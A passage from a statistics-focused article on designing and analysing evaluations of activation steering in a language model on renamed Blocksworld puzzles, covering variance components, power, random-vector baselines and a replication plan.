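Wang also split the variance of the differences into a part from chance in the models' answers and a part from the choice of questions. More runs per question reduce only the first part, which was usually larger. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from chance, so the choice of questions accounted for less than 20% of the variance. Wang's closest case to an intervention compares two training runs that started from the same model, using SWE-bench Verified. There, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the standard error from chance, so the choice of questions accounted for about 3% of the variance.

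The agent leaderboard provides another estimate. Hardy and colleagues point out that comparing two models on the same task with the same scaffold cancels the effects of benchmark, task and scaffold. The task × model term remains, and it corresponds to the item term in the steering study, with scaffolds in place of namings. In their linear analysis of pass-or-fail results, this term accounts for 4.7% of the total variance and the residual for 45.6%, so it makes up about 9% of the two combined. Within individual benchmarks, this share ranges from 4% to 18%, excluding two on which hardly any model used more than one scaffold.

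The last column below shows how these shares would affect the t-test on condition averages if everything else stayed as in the worked example.

| Comparison | Share of variance from items | False-positive rate, one-tailed 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| Two training runs from one model, SWE-bench Verified | About 3% | 8% |
| Pairs of models, nine agent benchmarks | About 9% | 13% |
| Pairs of models, MATH500 | Below 20% | Below 20% |

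The invented 10% is therefore realistic for a comparison between two different models. Steering changes one model slightly, which is more like the first row, so the true share for steering may well be smaller. But that row uses only one pair of training runs, and some of its chance variation came from changes between successive stages of training, which a steering study doesn't have.

Greedy decoding makes the comparison even harder. On a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that random variation in the answers was the larger part of the variance at a temperature of 0.8, while at 0.2 the choice of questions was, though the total barely changed. Lowering the temperature turns some of the random variation in each question's answers into a fixed result for that question. In the steering study, such a fixed result raises the item variance only if it recurs when the same puzzle appears in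 another vocabulary, and none of these datasets tests whether it does.

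## Planning a study: conditions, items, runs and held-out choices

A team that hasn't collected its data yet can use the variance formula to decide how many namings, puzzles and runs to pay for. Repeated runs call for one refinement, which is to split the residual into a puzzle's lasting response in one naming and the chance differences between runs, because repetition shrinks only the chance part. With K namings, n puzzles per naming and R runs per puzzle, the squared standard error of the mean improvement is

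σ²_cond/K + σ²_item/n + σ²_pair/(Kn) + σ²_run/(KnR)

where σ²_pair is the lasting part of the residual, σ²_run is the chance part, and each of the R steered runs has an unsteered run to go with it.

The worked example has a variance of 1 for namings, 100 for puzzles and 899 for the residual, in squared percentage points. Suppose 300 of the residual variance is lasting and 599 is chance. The table gives the four terms for several designs.

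| Design | Total runs | Naming term | Puzzle term | Pair term | Run term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 namings, same 100 puzzles | 2,800 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 1.31 |
| 28 namings, same 50 puzzles | 2,800 | 0.04 | 2.00 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 1.64 |
| 14 namings, same 25 puzzles, four runs each | 2,800 | 0.07 | 4.00 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| 14 namings, a different 100 puzzles in each | 2,800 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
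| 28 namings, a different 50 puzzles in each | 2,800 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| 14 namings, same 100 puzzles, four runs each | 11,200 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 1.18 |
| 14 namings, same 400 puzzles | 11,200 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

Going from 14 namings to 28 with half the puzzles halves the naming term but doubles the puzzle term, which raises their sum because the puzzle term is so much larger. Running every puzzle four times quadruples the number of runs and shrinks only the run term. Using the same number of runs to cover 400 puzzles nearly halves the standard error.

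These rankings depend on the variances. If steering's effect varied between namings with a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 1, and the puzzle variance were 30 instead of 100, the first two designs would be about equal, at 1.26 and 1.25 points. The best use of 2,800 runs would still be 28 namings with their own puzzles, at 0.99 points. A team can estimate the variances from a small pilot or from other people's results. Qiu found that public results from ten earlier AI systems, or even three, were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one.

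### What repeated runs can buy

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, because the models got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems. Those figures are for scores at a low temperature, so they don't carry over directly to improvements in score. In the worked example, unlimited runs would lower the standard error of the first design from 1.31 points to 1.13, or about 14%.

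Repeating runs on the same items makes more sense when new items take more resources to produce. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, on their benchmark, repetition becomes worthwhile once a new problem takes more than about 3.5 times the resources of one model attempt. A computer can generate Blocksworld puzzles with very little work, so adding puzzles is the better choice here. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar result for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and the best plan used all the available questions before adding new prompt wordings.

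A better reason to repeat some runs is to measure how much results vary by chance. A study with one run per puzzle can't separate the pair term from the run term, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs throughout. Two or three runs on a subset of the puzzles should be enough, since Zhou and colleagues got usable estimates from pilots of that size on half their problems.

The temperature must be high enough for runs to differ. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce variance, because that can turn chance variation into fixed differences between questions, which more runs can't reduce. Wang's results show this effect, and in one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions. A repeat of the steering study should use the model's usual temperature, unless the claim is about greedy decoding.

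### Giving each naming its own puzzles

The largest improvement in the table requires no extra runs. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, point out that giving each participant different items always has more power than a crossed design with the same number of responses, though researchers often expect the opposite. If 30 people each respond to 15 pictures, a crossed design shows everyone the same 15 pictures, while the alternative samples 450. Using different items also makes the condition averages independent, so the ordinary t-test is valid for a claim about puzzles in general.

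The main difficulty is usually finding enough items. This would be a problem for a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, but not for four-block puzzles, since 5,256 are possible.

A second drawback is that namings are no longer paired on the same puzzles, which makes comparisons between them less precise. Puzzle difficulty still cancels out of each naming's gain, but in the worked example, the chance variation in the difference between two namings' gains rises from 4.2 points to 4.5. Comparisons of baseline accuracy would lose more precision, because differences in puzzle difficulty would no longer cancel. The team also couldn't check whether the same puzzles respond to steering in every naming.

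When items are scarce, Judd and colleagues suggest running several smaller crossed experiments as a compromise, each with its own items. Two groups of seven namings, with 100 puzzles per group, would give a standard error of 1.10 points. Namings within a group would still share puzzles, so the analysis would need a mixed model.

### Power and exaggeration

The standard error for in-naming vectors at layer 20 was 0.84 points. If that were the true standard error, a one-tailed 5% test on 14 namings would need a true effect of about 2.2 points for 80% power, and a two-tailed test would need about 2.5. None of the eight refined settings had an average gain that large.

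When power is low, estimates that reach significance also tend to be too large. With a standard error of 0.84, an estimate has to be at least 1.771 × 0.84, or about 1.5 points, to be significant in a one-tailed test. If the true effect is 0.5 points, a study reaches significance only if random error raises its estimate by about a point or more.

| True effect (points) | Power, one-tailed 5% test | Average significant estimate (points) | Exaggeration |
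|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| 1.0 | 30% | 1.9 | 1.9 times |
| 1.5 | 52% | 2.1 | 1.4 times |
| 2.2 | 80% | 2.5 | 1.1 times |

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the last column the exaggeration ratio. They found that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and that below about 10% a significant estimate also has a substantial chance of having the wrong sign. In one of their examples, a survey of 2,972 people, the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter (p = 0.015). Other research on sex ratios suggests the true difference is well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, significant results from a study of that size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be about eight times too large on average.

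*Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* cautions that the significance threshold causes only part of this inflation. The usual ratio ignores the sign of each estimate, which raises the average even without a threshold. In the paper's example, with 10% power, the ratio is about 3.5 among significant results and would be 1.4 with no threshold. The one-tailed figures in the table don't have this problem, because their average estimate would equal the true effect if there were no threshold.

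The same calculation gives the number of namings to test. The standard error of 0.84 came from 14 gains with a standard deviation of 3.14 points. If gains from new namings varied by the same amount and the namings had independent puzzles, 80% power would require these numbers of namings.

| True effect (points) | Namings, one-tailed 5% test | Namings, two-tailed 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 29 | 37 |
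| 1.0 | 63 | 80 |

If every naming used the same 100 puzzles, even an unlimited number of namings might not be enough. In the worked example, the standard error can't fall below 1 point, so a valid one-tailed test for a 1.5-point effect could have at most about 44% power. Judd and colleagues describe this limit on power for experiments in general and cite a research area where the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge.

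Planning for 1.5 points may be optimistic. Gelman and Carlin warn against taking the assumed effect from a published estimate, particularly one that stood out because it was significant. The average over all eight refined settings, which involves no such selection, was 1.08 points. A team that can't include 63 namings should at least calculate its power for a 1-point effect before it starts.

### Choices to settle on other data

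If a team chooses the layer and mixing scale on one set of namings and puzzles and tests them on another, it can run a single test that needs no correction for the settings it tried. Both the namings and the puzzles should be new, since a layer might happen to work well on the original set of either. In a small study, this split noticeably reduces power. Using four of the 14 namings to choose the settings would leave ten for the test, and the true effect needed for 80% power in a one-tailed test would rise from 2.2 points to 2.7.

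To choose a layer with fewer steered runs, Hundia and colleagues first rank layers by how well the examples used to build the vector separate along its direction. The ranking itself requires no steered runs. On multiple-choice tests of behaviours such as sycophancy, trying only the three top-ranked layers took 15 steered settings instead of 110 and recovered a median of 97% of the best achievable gain. The ranking also worked fairly well for open-ended answers, but nobody has shown that it works for 15,000-token planning problems.

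The team should also write down one primary test in advance, specifying the kind of vector, the layer, the outcome, the expected direction of the effect and the rules for excluding data. It can still run any number of other tests if it labels them exploratory.

To avoid leakage, the team can build the vectors from namings outside the test set. This takes little extra work if those namings can come from earlier studies.

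A study that compares several settings with one baseline should run the baseline more than once. With eight settings, the most efficient number is about √8, or roughly three baseline runs for every run of each steered setting. Averaging three baseline runs instead of using one lowers the chance correlation between the settings' improvements from 1/2 to 1/4 and cuts the chance variance of each improvement by a third. The number of runs per puzzle rises only from 9 to 11.

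### Random vectors as a comparison distribution

The steering study's table has a single result for random vectors. A team that draws many random vectors can instead see where the refined vector ranks among them. With B random draws, the one-tailed p-value is

(1 + number of random vectors that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

so it takes at least 19 draws to reach 0.05. As in the direct comparison at layer 20, an unlucky baseline run can't affect the result.

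A strict test can require hundreds of random draws. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a steering vector with three families of random vectors and planned to use a 1% threshold, corrected for the three comparisons. Their first 100 draws per family were too few, because even a steering vector that beat every draw would have had a corrected p-value of 3/101, or about 0.03. They needed at least 299 draws per family and used 320.

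How random vectors are generated matters as much as how many there are. Luo and colleagues' vector beat all 320 vectors with random directions. They also made 320 vectors by rebuilding the original from the same pairs of examples, after randomly swapping the two examples within some pairs. Four of these beat the original, so the comparison failed the 1% threshold. But all four pointed in a similar direction to the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Researchers should report how similar the comparison vectors are to the real one, because a randomized vector can keep much of the direction that the randomization was meant to remove.

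Completely random vectors have the opposite weakness of being too easy to beat. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, chose each model's layer and strength on calibration data, then compared vectors of equal length on 64 new prompts. On a scale where 1 is the effect of a strong reference intervention, the intended vector scored 0.54 in a Qwen model and a random one scored 0.18. But three other meaningful vectors, including one built for a different task, scored between 0.61 and 0.67, so beating the random vector did not show that the effect was specific to the intended direction. In a Llama model, only the intended vector worked.

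A few draws are enough when effects are large. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random vectors, and its main standardized effect stayed between 4.84 and 5.06 whichever one was subtracted. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used 20 per family and treated the comparison as descriptive, because 20 draws are too few to locate the extreme tail of a distribution.

For long planning problems, a full comparison distribution may require too many runs. Nineteen random vectors, each tested on 1,400 puzzle attempts, would take 26,600 runs, nearly twice as many as the whole table of nine tests. Drawing a new random vector for each naming instead takes no more runs than using the same one everywhere, and it prevents one unusual draw from shifting all the results together. It supports a comparison with the average random vector, but it doesn't show how unusual the refined vector is.

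### A plan for repeating the 14-naming study

The original study can supply the vectors and settings for a repeat, so every new naming can go towards the test.

1. **Claim.** Cross-naming vectors raise QwQ-32B's average accuracy on four-block puzzles, across vocabularies that people write and in which the model doesn't recognise Blocksworld.
2. **Settings.** Build the vectors from the original 14 namings. Use layer 20, a mixing scale of 2/3 and the original window of tokens. A gain at layer 40 would be harder to interpret, because shuffled vectors also helped in the later layers.
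3. **Namings.** Ask 40 people to write one vocabulary each, without seeing the others. A vocabulary is only nine words, four for actions and five for facts about the blocks.
4. **Exclusions.** Drop a vocabulary if the model names Blocksworld in more than a tenth of its unsteered attempts, and replace it with one from a reserve list. Count answers that exceed the token limit as failures.
5. **Puzzles.** Draw a separate random set of 100 for each naming, leaving out the original 300.
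6. **Runs.** Generate the first 2,500 tokens of each attempt once. Continue from there twice without steering, once with the refined vectors and once with shuffled ones.
7. **Primary test.** Subtract the average of the two unsteered results from the steered result, average within each naming, and run a two-tailed 5% t-test on the 40 averages. The predicted direction is a gain.
8. **Second test.** If the first test shows a significant gain, run the same test on the refined results minus the shuffled ones. No correction is necessary, because a false positive in the primary test is the only way to reach this step when steering has no effect.
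9. **Checks.** Repeat both tests with sign flips, and report the results whether or not they agree.

Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the model represents "stack" and "unstack" more similarly than other pairs of actions, so a shuffle that swaps those two changes little. Four shuffles avoid this by giving "stack" and "unstack" the vectors for "pick up" and "put down", and vice versa. The team can pick one of the four at random for each naming. The comparison with no steering comes first because shuffled vectors may lower accuracy, so beating them would not by itself show that refined vectors help.

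With the variances from the worked example, the primary test would have about 85% power for a true effect of 1.5 points and 52% for 1 point. The second test would have about 80% power for a difference of 1.5 points. The plan uses 16,000 continuations to test one claim, slightly more than the roughly 14,000 runs that the original table spread over ten settings. At the lengths the team reported, the 16,000 continuations would total roughly 250 million tokens.

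The plan tests only one set of vectors in one model. Because each vocabulary has its own puzzles, it can't measure whether the same puzzles respond in every vocabulary. With 100 puzzles per vocabulary, the individual results are too imprecise to show which vocabularies respond best.

### What to report

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions, the number of independent groups they came from, and each score with its standard error. For comparisons, Miller also recommends publishing the paired difference and the correlation between the two sets of scores. A study of an intervention should report a few things beyond these.

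- The pass or fail result for every item, condition and run, including the baseline. For the plan above, this is a table with 16,000 rows.
- Which items, vectors and baseline runs the conditions have in common.
- Every layer, scale and kind of vector the team tried, including those it tried while tuning.
- The unit of analysis, the population the claim covers, and the mean effect with its interval and degrees of freedom.
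- The number of comparison vectors, how the team matched their strength to the real one, and their similarity to it.

### When to leave out the test

Sometimes a team can run only a few conditions. With five namings, 100 separate puzzles in each and the variances from the worked example, a two-tailed test would need a true effect of about 5.5 points to reach 80% power. A p-value from such a study would mostly reflect the study's size. The team would do better to publish the five improvements, their mean and the number of puzzles that changed in each direction, and to say that the results can't yet be generalized to other vocabularies.

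A description is also enough for a first sweep over layers, which is done to choose what to test next, and for an intervention that will be used only under the conditions already tested. In the second case, uncertainty about the items may still matter, and an interval for the average over those fixed conditions is more useful than a test of whether the gain would extend to others.
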